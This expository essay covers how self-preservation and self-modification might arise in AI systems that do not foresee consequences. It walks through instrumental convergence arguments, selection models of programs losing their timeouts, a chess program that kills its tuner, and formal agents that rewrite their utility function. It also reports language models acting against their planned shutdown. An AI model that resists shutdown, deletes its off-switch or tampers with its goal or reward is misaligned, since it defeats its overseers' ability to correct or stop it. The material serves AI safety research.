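# Self-preservation and self-modification in algorithms that do not reason about consequences

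## The argument for ordinary agents and the question it leaves open

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would adopt many of the same means, such as staying in operation and keeping their goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines an agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it expects to serve those goals best. AI safety researchers rely on instrumental convergence to predict some of an advanced system's behavior without knowing its goal. In particular, they predict that such a system would resist shutdown and would guard and improve its own code.

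The argument for the claim depends on the agent working out that its survival or its code matters to its goal, and acting accordingly. Many algorithms do no such reasoning. A thermostat controller and a program that learns a video game by trial and error both have code that affects how well they perform, but neither has to represent that fact. Whether such algorithms can still end up protecting or altering their own code is an open question, and stating it properly requires knowing what the original argument relies on.

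### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. His later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), summarizes the case for self-protection: a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on, even though survival is not part of that goal.

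Self-improvement follows from the same goal. In a conference talk on the paper, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained that changes to a system's own software are special because they affect everything the system does afterward. A faster search algorithm, for example, helps in every later game, not just one as a good move does. Such changes are also dangerous, since an edit that subtly altered the goal would make the system behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before they edit anything and to write their goals down explicitly. He doubts that designers could prevent the editing by denying a system access to its machine code, because a capable system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the computations it cannot do itself.

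The robot also has reason to keep its goal as it is. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that the robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it judges the change by its current goal and the change would make it play less chess. He allows for unusual cases in which a system would rewrite its goal anyway. If storing the goal takes up scarce memory, the system might delete parts that it never expects to use. It might also add a desire for retribution and let its rivals see it, since a rival who knows that retaliation is certain has reason to hold back.

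Many later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his instrumental convergence thesis, achieving some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals (goals it has for their own sake) and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being around. Another is keeping its present goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, because an agent is more likely to work for those goals later if it still has them. Bostrom regards this as more fundamental than survival for software, because stopping one copy of a program that can copy itself does little harm to its goal, provided the other copies keep that goal.

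Bostrom makes a weaker case for self-improvement than Omohundro does. Better reasoning generally helps an agent decide well, but it takes time and storage, and an agent with access to reliable experts may not need much of its own. He cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. His example is that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so serves most of their goals.

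*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the self-preservation argument as a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving its goals by preserving itself. The conclusion is that agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation. The paper argues that the argument needs additional assumptions to show that shutting AI systems down would be catastrophically difficult. Even the step from premise to conclusion has a gap that matters here, because something can be useful to a system without the system pursuing it. For example, a battery-powered thermostat would regulate the room for longer with a better battery, but it does nothing to get one.

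Philosophers still disagree about goal preservation. Using decision theory, Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* that even when an agent's desires are chosen at random, rationality biases its choices in certain directions, including toward preserving those desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reply in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that, in effect, rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to one of its goals. Their objection does not apply to the argument for self-preservation, and it concerns what rationality requires, which is not quite the same as what a given machine will do. A machine that always picks the action that ranks highest by its current goal would keep that goal in most cases, whether or not abandoning it would be irrational.

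### An agent that knows it has code

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI alignment, restated the argument for code in particular on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia for which he wrote many of the alignment articles. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* argues that a consequentialist agent will by default acquire subgoals about its code if it understands that it has code and that the code is relevant to its goals. For example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips will prefer that a shutdown procedure in its code not run, because running it would result in fewer paperclips. Nobody has to add this preference, since it comes from executing the rest of the program. One part of the code, when it runs, thus produces a reason to disable another part.

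The agent need not be able to edit itself directly. Yudkowsky mentions that it might break into the platform it runs on, use a robot to operate a programming console, persuade its programmers to make the change, or build a new agent with the code it prefers. Each route requires the agent to know a fair amount about its situation. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* describes this knowledge: that it is an AI running on a computer, that there are programmers around it with their own beliefs and aims, and that all this is part of a larger world relevant to its goals.

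According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, to resist an off-switch an agent needs both knowledge of its situation and the ability to plan across domains, using facts about hardware and about people. Yudkowsky judged in about 2016 that learning algorithms were nowhere near meeting these two conditions. That judgement is now dated. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews tests in which language models learned of their own planned shutdown and took steps against it. Chin still cautions that the theory does not predict self-protection in every AI system. It gives only a possible reason for self-protection in a capable system whose goal is better served by staying active.

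Yudkowsky argues that none of this requires a separate urge to survive. In Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, he compares assuming such an urge to meeting people on an aeroplane and concluding that they must enjoy buying tickets, when they bought them to get somewhere. Likewise, a strong chess program has no separate drive to protect its pawns. It usually keeps them because that helps it win, but it gives one up when the sacrifice leads to checkmate. By the same reasoning, the paperclip agent would accept shutdown if it forecast that this would lead to more paperclips, for example because a better machine would replace it.

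### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky's word for the reasoning involved is "consequentialism", which in his usage has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines it as choosing an action because one forecasts that it leads to a preferred outcome. The page spells out what we take for granted when we infer that a paperclip maximiser would improve itself. Carried over to the shutdown procedure, the assumptions are these:

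- The agent can forecast what will happen if it deletes the procedure and what will happen if it leaves the procedure in place.
- The forecasts come out as more paperclips in the one case and fewer in the other.
- The agent ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.
- The agent performs whichever action it forecasts will lead to more.

In symbols, let *U* be the number of paperclips, *d* the option of deleting the procedure and *k* the option of keeping it. The agent prefers deletion when

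$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid d] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid k],$$

that is, when the number of paperclips it expects after deleting is greater than the number it expects after keeping. (It needs expected numbers and not just a ranking because its forecasts are uncertain.) The inequality makes the demands of the argument easy to see. The agent must have a model good enough to fill in both sides, which means a model that contains its own code and connects that code to paperclips. It must also have *d* among the options it considers in the first place. And beating *k* is not enough to settle what the agent does, since some third option might beat both. Yudkowsky's illustration is a traveller to San Francisco who could buy a ticket for 20,000 dollars, which is certainly more useful for getting there than staying home, but who could also buy one elsewhere for 400.

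The argument no longer works if the agent has no model of the code. Deletion might still produce more paperclips, but nothing in the agent would make it act on that fact.

### What "non-consequentialist" can mean

An algorithm can fall short of these assumptions in quite different ways, and writers use "non-consequentialist" for several of them.

Some algorithms make no forecasts. A lookup table pairs each input with a stored output, and a reflex such as the knee jerk works in much the same way. Yudkowsky uses the term "pseudoconsequentialist" for slightly more complex algorithms that are easy to mistake for planners, such as a program that has learned the video game Pong. The program may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may only be repeating what won last time. A rat that has learned a maze can also be repeating what worked before, and its behaviour looks like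 foresight as long as the maze stays the same. A change in the environment exposes the difference between repetition and planning. For example, natural selection had shaped humans to reproduce in an older environment, and it did not immediately adjust when they began using birth control.

A chess program that searches many moves ahead forecasts only what happens on the board. Its model contains pieces and squares but no computer, plug or programmer. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that the program's goal has meaning only inside the search space for which its designers defined it, so tactics outside that space cannot arise, however much computing power one adds. The objection seems right for such a program, but it does not apply to Omohundro's robot. He is talking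 about a system that acts in the world, and his argument in the talk requires the system to have at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions. The post anticipates the reply that one could widen the search space. The difference between the harmless program and the worrying robot is then whether the model has grown to include the machine that runs it.

A strict promise-keeper differs in that its preferences are about acts rather than outcomes, though it may forecast as well as any other agent, including about itself. If breaking one promise today would let it keep five next year, it still keeps today's. If someone proposes to reprogram it as a liar, it can foresee the broken promises that would follow, but its rule only forbids breaking promises now and assigns no value to how many are kept in the future. Such an agent might begin as a consequentialist. Bostrom points out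 that an agent could adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists a similar case among the exceptions to goal preservation, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts.

From here on, a non-consequentialist algorithm is one that does not predict and compare the consequences of changes to its own code. Lookup tables and chess programs qualify. The promise-keeper is a borderline case because it may predict those consequences without basing its choice on them.

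The question has some practical importance because advanced AI may not consist of planning agents. Everitt and colleagues report the researcher Eric Drexler's view that AI development could become superhumanly intelligent as a collection of specialised tools, none of which is an agent. They also report the worry that people will be tempted to turn such tools into agents, and that a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if none of its parts has them. If Drexler is right, the classic argument does not cover a large class of powerful systems.

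### Changing the code and acting on the code

Two questions about such algorithms are easy to confuse. The first is whether an outer process changes the algorithm's code. This process could be natural selection, a developer choosing between versions, or gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The answer is often yes, but it is not very interesting, since gradient descent changes a network throughout training without the network doing anything to cause the change.

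The main question here is whether the algorithm itself comes to act in ways that change or protect its code. It does not have to foresee this effect. A program whose behaviour kept its parameters fixed would count, even if nothing in it represented those parameters. Outer processes are relevant where they produce such behaviour.

In his talk, Omohundro contrasts competition with self-examination as ways of removing irrationality. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit one another's irrationalities, and this pressure tends to remove these irrationalities. But it acts only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, while a system that examines its own structure can consider every weakness it might have. If he is right, self-protection without foresight should have more gaps than the reasoned kind, with defences against dangers that have already struck but none against entirely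 new ones.

It may also be less flexible. Yudkowsky notes that humans have a separate drive of curiosity, whereas a pure paperclip maximiser would value information only for the paperclips it led to. He attributes this drive to natural selection working on creatures that spent a long time learning by reinforcement before they could plan. He also suggests that optimising a system for one thing could optimise an internal property that affects it, even if the system has no model of the link. In his most concrete example, programmers give a system more computing power, the system starts to do better, and training reinforces the related behaviour. The system could then pick up a habit of acquiring computing power without representing that it runs on a computer.

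## How optimising one thing can optimise another without foresight

Yudkowsky gives the suggestion a single paragraph, at the end of the Arbital page on agents that know they have code. He uses *Y* for the result the AI is optimising and *X* for an internal property of the program, such as how much it explores. He calls optimising *X* by way of *Y*, with no model of the link between them, implicit consequentialism, and writes that pressure towards self-modification "could arise" from it. He makes no stronger claim and gives no mechanism or example.

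### Two meanings of "implicit consequentialism"

Yudkowsky states this a little more precisely in a comment on *Implicit consequentialism*, an Arbital page by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had used the phrase for something else, but Yudkowsky had wanted it for one of two kinds of optimisation. In the implicit kind, a process that optimises for *Y* without explicit reasoning also optimises for *X* if *X* varies and has a causal influence on *Y*. An explicit consequentialist, such as the paperclip agent, sets out to change *X* because it knows that *X* matters. Yudkowsky gives natural selection as an example of the implicit kind and humans as an example of the explicit kind. A runner who knows that lung capacity affects her times can set out to increase it. If larger lungs once helped some animals escape predators, those animals left more offspring and larger lungs became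 common, though nothing in the process represented lungs or predators.

The comment states that *X* has to vary, a requirement the paragraph leaves out. It is also more careful than Yudkowsky's older essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, which describes human curiosity as the result of "consequentialist reasoning by DNA". DNA does not reason, and the comment at least qualifies the claim with the word "implicit".

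Christiano (2016) describes a machine that always acts as its user would instruct it to. If the user chooses actions for their consequences, the machine's behaviour will also be directed at those consequences, but only because of the user's reasoning. It would resist shutdown only if the user would tell it to. Because nobody gives the machine a goal, there is no risk of giving it the wrong one. Arbital's *Act based agents* describes the wider family of such systems, which serve their users' short-term preferences and have only as much foresight as their users do.

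Christiano calls this the best case, but adds that the system "may be optimizing internally, and is itself optimized". The second half of that caveat brings back implicit consequentialism in Yudkowsky's sense. If developers train the machine on users' ratings, training will tend to adjust any internal property that affects ratings, whether or not any user asked for it, and the machine can end up with tendencies that nobody thought of. Christiano hopes to make all of this optimisation reflect the user's preferences, but he presents that as an aim rather than something he knows how to do. Yudkowsky asked whether "proxy consequentialism" would do as a name for Christiano's idea. From here on, "implicit consequentialism" has Yudkowsky's meaning.

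### A population of programs with a timeout

In an invented example, a server runs a large population of programs in rounds. Each program completes some tasks, and the server copies it into the next round in proportion to how many it completed. Most of the programs contain a timeout, a line that stops them after one minute, which is roughly analogous to the paperclip agent's shutdown procedure. One program in ten skips the timeout, completes more tasks and leaves 1.5 copies on average, while the rest leave 1. No program has any representation of timeouts or of copying.

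George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation around 1970 that describes what happens next. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives, it reads

$$\Delta \bar{X} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, X)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta X)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The symbols have these meanings here:

- *X* is 1 for a program that skips the timeout and 0 for one that obeys it. Its average, $\bar{X}$, is therefore the share of programs that skip.
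- $\Delta\bar{X}$ is the change in that share from one round to the next.
- *w* is the number of copies a program leaves, which biologists call its fitness, and $\bar{w}$ is the average number.
- Cov(*w*, *X*) is the covariance of copies and skipping across the population: the average of *w* times *X*, minus the average of *w* times the average of *X*. It is positive when the programs that skip leave more copies than the others.
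- Δ*X*, without the bar, is the difference between a program's own *X* and the average *X* of its copies.
- E takes the average over all programs in the earlier round.

The average number of copies is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.05. The average of *w* times *X* is 0.15, so the covariance is 0.15 − 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.045. Dividing by 1.05 gives 0.043. If every copy is faithful, Δ*X* is zero for every program and the rest of the equation is zero, so the share that skips the timeout rises from 10% to 14.3%.

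The ratio of skippers to other programs grows by half each round, from 1 to 9 at the start to more than 9 to 1 after 11 rounds. By then, more than 90% of the programs run without a working timeout. As Frank explains, Price's equation describes one step of change, and following a population for longer takes further assumptions. The 90% figure assumes that copying stays faithful and that the numbers 1.5 and 1 hold in every round, which they might not on a server clogged with programs that never stop.

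Now suppose that copying is unreliable and 40% of the skippers' copies come out with a working timeout. Skipping is as useful as before, so the covariance part still adds 4.3 percentage points. But Δ*X* is now −0.4 for the skippers, so the other part of the equation is 0.1 × 1.5 × (−0.4) / 1.05, a loss of 5.7 points. The share falls to 8.6%. At this starting share, a loss rate of 30% would leave the share unchanged. If only 10% of the copies lost the trait, the share would climb and settle at 70%, while any loss rate above a third would eventually eliminate the trait.

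Other versions of the story are just as easy to work out. All of these begin with a 10% share:

| What happens on the server | From selection (points) | From copying (points) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skippers leave 1.5 copies, the rest 1 | +4.3 | 0 | 14.3% |
| The same, but 40% of skippers' copies lose the trait | +4.3 | −5.7 | 8.6% |
| Skippers tend to hang and leave 0.5 copies, the rest 1 | −4.7 | 0 | 5.3% |
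| Skipping speeds up the whole server, so all leave 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Skipping makes no difference, but 5% of the others' copies lose their timeout by accident | 0 | +4.5 | 14.5% |

In the last row, the share rises slightly more than in the first row, but without any optimisation. An observer who saw only that timeouts were disappearing could not tell whether the cause was selection or a common copying error.

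Some biologists think the Price equation is empty. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the opposition. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to be told this, and that the equation is useful as a definition of selection, not as a prediction. Both sides accept that it is an identity, so nobody can show by algebra alone that real programs will drop their timeouts. The algebra only identifies the facts the answer depends on.

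### Four conditions

Gardner also gives the covariance in a form that exposes those facts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, X) = \beta \times \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Var(*X*) is the variance of *X*, which measures how much the programs differ in it, and β is the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating the number of copies to *X*. On the server, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the slope is 0.5 because programs that skip have half a copy more on average. Their product is 0.045, as before.

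The slope has two links in it. Say that skipping the timeout lets a program complete two more tasks, and that the server makes a quarter of a copy more for each extra task. Two times a quarter is the half copy. If the server began choosing programs at random, skippers would still complete more tasks, but the slope would be zero. Adding the requirement on copying gives four conditions under which optimising *Y* will tend to optimise *X*:

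1. *X* varies.
2. *X* affects *Y*.
3. The effect reaches the selecting or learning process.
4. The change persists.

They closely resemble the geneticist Richard Lewontin's recipe for natural selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes the recipe: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. The main difference is the separation of the effect on *Y* from the effect on selection. In biology the two are hard to separate, because reproduction is both the outcome that matters and the means of selection. They are easy to separate in software, where a program may do better work in some way that its developers never measure.

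*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI agents and lists "self-preserving" beside "accurate" and "cheap" among the traits that would help an agent replace its rivals. Whether self-preservation would help depends largely on who does the selecting. The covariance between resisting interruption and fitness is positive if agents that resist simply stay in service longer, but negative if developers test for such resistance and discard the versions that show it.

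Yudkowsky requires *X* to have a causal influence on *Y*, whereas the covariance in the equation requires only an association. If the programmer who forgot the timeouts also wrote a faster sorting routine, and that routine alone explained the extra copies, timeouts would still disappear at the same rate. Finding that training has strengthened a self-protective tendency therefore does not show that the tendency did something useful.

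To spread, a variant must also do better than its competitors. Yudkowsky, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), describes a gene that leads its bearer to save the whole species. The gene does not spread, because every other gene benefits equally. The case in the fourth row of the table has the same structure.

Yudkowsky wrote that post against the view that limited resources and competition are enough to produce evolution, and most of it is about persistence. Corporations compete, fail and occasionally spin off new ones, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, no more than four generations of selection can accumulate. DNA copying introduces about one error per hundred million letters per generation, which is why a gene with a 3% advantage can last the 768 generations he allows for it to spread. A weaker advantage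 requires more faithful copying. If skipping the timeout had produced 3% more copies instead of 50%, a loss rate of 3% would have been enough to eliminate it.

The conditions also show where to intervene. Yudkowsky mentions a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt a self-copying device's replication instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the whole. Almost any altered copy would then fail, leaving no variation for selection to act on, however strong the competition.

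His own list has more than four requirements. For example, new individuals must frequently replace a good part of the population, and the whole process must continue for many rounds. But that list is for complex adaptations, such as an eye, and one reader pointed out in the comments that dangerous changes can be simple. The reader imagined self-copying nanobots with a separate circuit that halts replication, where a single mutation that breaks the circuit is enough to start exponential growth. This matters for self-preservation because losing an off-switch takes much less evolution than evolving a defence against one.

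### When there is only one program

Developers usually train an AI system as a single network, repeatedly adjusting the same set of parameters, rather than as a population of competing copies. The Price equation therefore does not obviously apply.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends it to this case. He writes one step of change in a list of parameters θ as

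$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \xi.$$

The force **f** is typically the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The matrix **M** rescales the step, **b** covers changes that do not come directly from performance, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In a population, **M** is the variance of the traits and **f** is the slope of fitness on them, so **Mf** is the covariance from Price's equation. As the population narrows to a single point, the slope across individuals becomes the gradient used in gradient descent. Frank regards the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it has the same limits as Price's equation.

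An internal property *X* is usually not one of the parameters but something that depends on many of them, such as how often a network chooses risky moves. For plain gradient training, with a small step size η and measured performance *U*, the change in *X* after one step is approximately

$$\Delta X \approx \eta\, \nabla X \cdot \nabla U.$$

Here ∇*X* and ∇*U* list how fast *X* and *U* change as each parameter changes, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. *X* rises if the adjustments that improve measured performance also happen to raise *X*. This can happen without rival networks as long as *X* depends on parameters that training can change, since that dependence plays the role of variation.

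The formula contains *U*, not *Y*. Training follows the slopes that the algorithm computes or estimates. If *X* improves results by a route those slopes leave out, the improvement is real but does not influence how the parameters change. Otherwise similar learning algorithms differ in which routes their slopes include, and reinforcement learning experiments have shown this difference.

Arthur's account of selection needs neither copies nor gradients. For selection to accumulate, he argues, a single system needs only features that vary at random, states that last for different lengths of time, and enough continuity that each state lasts about as long as the one before it. He illustrates this with a single lock of 23 letter wheels. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second and waits for the right phrase should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right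 letter, ten minutes is enough. If correct letters slip too often, the process crosses what Arthur calls an error threshold and does no better than guessing, which is the same failure as the 40% loss on the server.

His argument applies directly to self-preservation, because persistence is the property that accumulates. Changes that make a system's state more stable last longer than changes that make it less stable. Suppose a program has a setting that flips at random between two values, staying at one for an hour on average and at the other for 99 hours. The setting will be at the more stable value 99% of the time. The program is therefore nearly always in a state that resists change, even though it has no task and nobody rewarded stability. That state need not be good for anything else.

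### Pressure without a plan

The four conditions produce optimisation pressure, a systematic tendency for a property to become more common or stronger. On the server, this pressure depends on how the programs are doing in the current round. If the administrator starts deleting programs that run for more than an hour, skipping the timeout immediately becomes a disadvantage. An agent that had disabled its timeout for a reason might foresee this and switch it back on for a while, but the population can change only by losing the programs that skip it.

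Even fitness itself is not guaranteed to increase. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but a program can design a successor quite unlike itself, and the line never returns to an earlier design. In Price's equation, the term for copying can then outweigh the term for selection. In Harris's simplest case, each program has exactly one possible successor, so selection has no alternatives to act on and fitness can fall towards zero.

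Harris recovers the expected result by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, roughly a line of descendants just like it. Fitness in the population then converges to the highest value that the designs can reach. Because the theorem assumes locking, it is not evidence that programs will come to preserve themselves, but it does show how much the outcome can depend on whether they do.

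The pressure may also act on a property that does not affect how many copies a program leaves today. Harris reviews an example from evolutionary theory called survival of the flattest. Programs on a high but narrow peak of fitness leave many copies, but errors ruin most of them. Programs on a lower, broader peak leave fewer copies, but most of these work. Suppose copying can disturb two settings. By Harris's formula, programs that leave three copies each, on a peak only as wide as the typical error, grow in the long run by a factor of about 1.15 per round. Programs that leave two copies each, on a peak ten times as wide as the error, grow by a factor of 1.81 and come to outnumber the others. Tolerance of copying errors is a highly internal property, and its benefit appears only in later rounds.

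So far, no program has acted on its own code. The skippers on the server never had working timeouts to alter, and the server did all the selecting. Self-modification requires *X* to be a behaviour, which means the program must have some action that affects its code and must sometimes take that action, if only by accident.

A third group of programs could contain a timeout and delete it whenever they run. They would complete as many tasks as the skippers and also leave 1.5 copies, so the equation gives the same result for both groups. Selection for working without a timeout therefore favours programs that edit themselves, provided some already exist, but no more than it favours programs with nothing to edit.

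Whether the editing lasts depends on which file the server copies. If it copies the edited file, the next round of programs has no timeout to delete, so the deleting routine no longer helps them, and copying errors can ruin it without putting them at a disadvantage. If the server copies the original file, every program in every round must delete the timeout again, and a program whose routine breaks loses its advantage. A habit of self-modification therefore lasts only if the obstacle it removes keeps coming back. Developers would create such an obstacle if they restored a shutdown procedure with each release.

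Strong enough optimisation might also produce a system that does foresee consequences. On the Arbital page about consequentialist cognition, Yudkowsky observes that natural selection does not plan, but it optimised reproduction so hard that it eventually produced humans, who do. He worries that hard optimisation of a machine's internals could do the same. The ordinary instrumental convergence argument would then apply to the resulting system, and the implicit argument would explain only how that system arose.

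### A chess program that runs out of memory

In a forum debate about goal-directed AI, one participant said that a chess program searching a tree of moves would never arrive at killing the other programs on its computer. Another described a hypothetical way it could, in which every step is ordinary computing.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. The search can be wide, examining many alternatives, or deep, following a few of them a long way. A wide search uses a lot of memory. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system frees some by killing a program, though not always the one that caused the shortage. If it kills a different program while AlphaZero is playing chess, AlphaZero can use the freed memory to search more positions and play better. A system that learned from its results might settle on searching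 very widely at the start of a game, until other programs died, and then using the freed memory. It would have no representation of memory or other programs, and no action that refers to them.

In one version of the chess program, the programmer has fixed the settings. A wide search may well exhaust the memory and kill other programs in every game, and the chess program may win more often as a result. The width of the search, *X*, then affects the win rate, *Y*, but nothing that happens in a game can change the width. The programmer has written a program with a nasty side effect that will be the same after a million games. The original remark is correct for this version.

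Suppose a tuning program now tries different widths and keeps whichever wins most. The width varies and the tuner saves its choice, so the remaining question is whether the benefit shows up in the results. If the freed memory raises the win rate from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 games at each setting for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A tuner that tried each width for only 50 games would choose mostly by luck. With enough games, it would settle on the width that uses more memory and keep it for as long as that width won more games.

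AlphaZero is somewhere between these versions. The participant who proposed the example conceded that, depending on how the search passes its results back to the network, the benefit might look like noise in the network's estimates of positions. He thought that variants where the network directly controls the shape of the search should be able to detect it.

Another participant objected that the effect depends entirely on details of memory management, which no general theory of goals would lead a programmer to check, and that a simple cap on memory would prevent it. Both points are correct. A cap works because it stops a wider search from causing other programs to be killed. Tuning on a machine that runs nothing else would also remove the pressure towards widths that kill other programs, though a width chosen there for other reasons could still do damage on other machines. But the objection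 is a stronger argument against trying to prove theorems about such systems than against the mechanism itself. A programmer who knows that tuning can exploit any way a setting affects the score has a reason to look for such effects.

The tuned program acquires memory but does not modify its own code. A small change to the set-up brings it closer to self-preservation. If the tuner runs on the same computer, one of the widths it tries may use so much memory that the operating system kills the tuner. That width then stays in place, whether or not it wins games, because only the tuner could have changed it. Playing chess has protected the program's settings, and the program will keep using them until somebody restarts the tuner.

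## Formal models of agents that do and do not foresee changes to themselves

The chess program that shuts down its tuner preserves its settings by accident. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies a chess agent that can rewrite its own goal as easily as it makes a move, and shows mathematically that whether it would do so depends on how it values the future. One of the agents compared in the paper plans its moves normally but does not forecast changes to itself, so it is a good test of whether self-modification needs foresight.

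### A chess agent with access to its own goal

The agent plays chess through a text interface. At each step it submits a string such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function, the formula it uses to score what happens, initially returns the latest reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good chess moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

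Everitt and colleagues generalise the example by giving every action two parts. One part is what the agent does in the world, and the other selects its utility function for the next step. The agent stays the same if it selects its current function. In a second version of the model, the agent directly selects its next policy, the rule that determines each action from everything the agent has seen and done so far. In both versions, the agent can play Knight F3 and rewrite itself in the same step.

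Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's abilities in their model. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, and the effect of each change is explicit. A proof that such an agent will leave itself alone therefore also covers less able agents. They also assume "modification independence", which means that neither the world's response nor the utility score depends on whether the agent has edited itself. The chess agent loses points only for any bad moves that follow from an edit, not for the edit itself.

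They count accidents as self-modification. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer changes its future policy, just as a robot does when it plugs itself into a terminal and patches its code.

### Three ways to value the same future

All three agents add up the utility that they expect over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes utility count for less the later it comes. The agents differ in whose utility function does the scoring and whose policy they use to predict their later moves:

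- The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function that it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent scores the future by its current function. It also predicts that its current policy will choose all its later moves, even if it is about to replace that policy.
- The realistic agent scores the future by its current function but predicts its later moves from the policy that it will actually have.

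In slightly simplified notation, the value *Q* of taking action *a* after history *h* is

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{next}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{\text{now}}}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(h')\big]$$

Here *h′* is the history once the world has responded, and *V* is the value of everything after that, calculated by the same formula. In the ignorant and realistic cases, *u*<sub>now</sub> remains the function the agent has when it chooses, however far ahead it looks.

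To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the chess agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step with its original goal. Once its utility function always returns 1, it rates every move equally, so it plays carelessly and earns 0.1 per step.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of switching to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
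| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent therefore submits the command. Utility never exceeds 1 per step, so no plan can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, and a constant utility of 1 reaches that maximum whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues prove the general result as Theorem 14 and add that it still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts its own later moves. In the worst case, the modified agent acts only to survive and keep receiving its perfect score, and is hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and they leave open which conditions lead to which result.

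The ignorant agent assigns the same value to changing itself and to leaving itself alone (Theorem 15). The proof compares two policies that make the same moves and differ only in which successor they select at one step. The agent uses its current policy to predict both futures, so it predicts the same moves, replies and rewards for each. It might submit the command that returns 1, or one that ruins its ability to produce legal moves, and it would expect no loss from either. The main risk for such an agent is that it damages itself by accident.

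An agent can be ignorant in this sense even though it knows that it has code. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose model of the world includes self-modification could still use the ignorant value function. Such an agent would know that it could modify itself but would not use that knowledge when valuing the change.

The realistic agent judges the change by its current goal and rejects the command because its later self would play worse chess. By Theorem 16, if such an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. An optimal policy would not select a worse successor, since that would lower the value of its own action. The successor is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to its choice of successor.

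The agent may still edit itself in harmless ways, for example to save computing time. The theorem also does not cover situations that the agent's choices never lead to, or a different kind of cheating, in which the agent alters the chessboard program to send high rewards for lost games.

Bill Hibbard had already proved in 2012 that at least one optimal agent never modifies itself. This guarantee is weaker than Theorem 16, which rules out harmful changes even when the agent settles ties arbitrarily. Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, because an agent that is indifferent to change loses nothing by staying the same.

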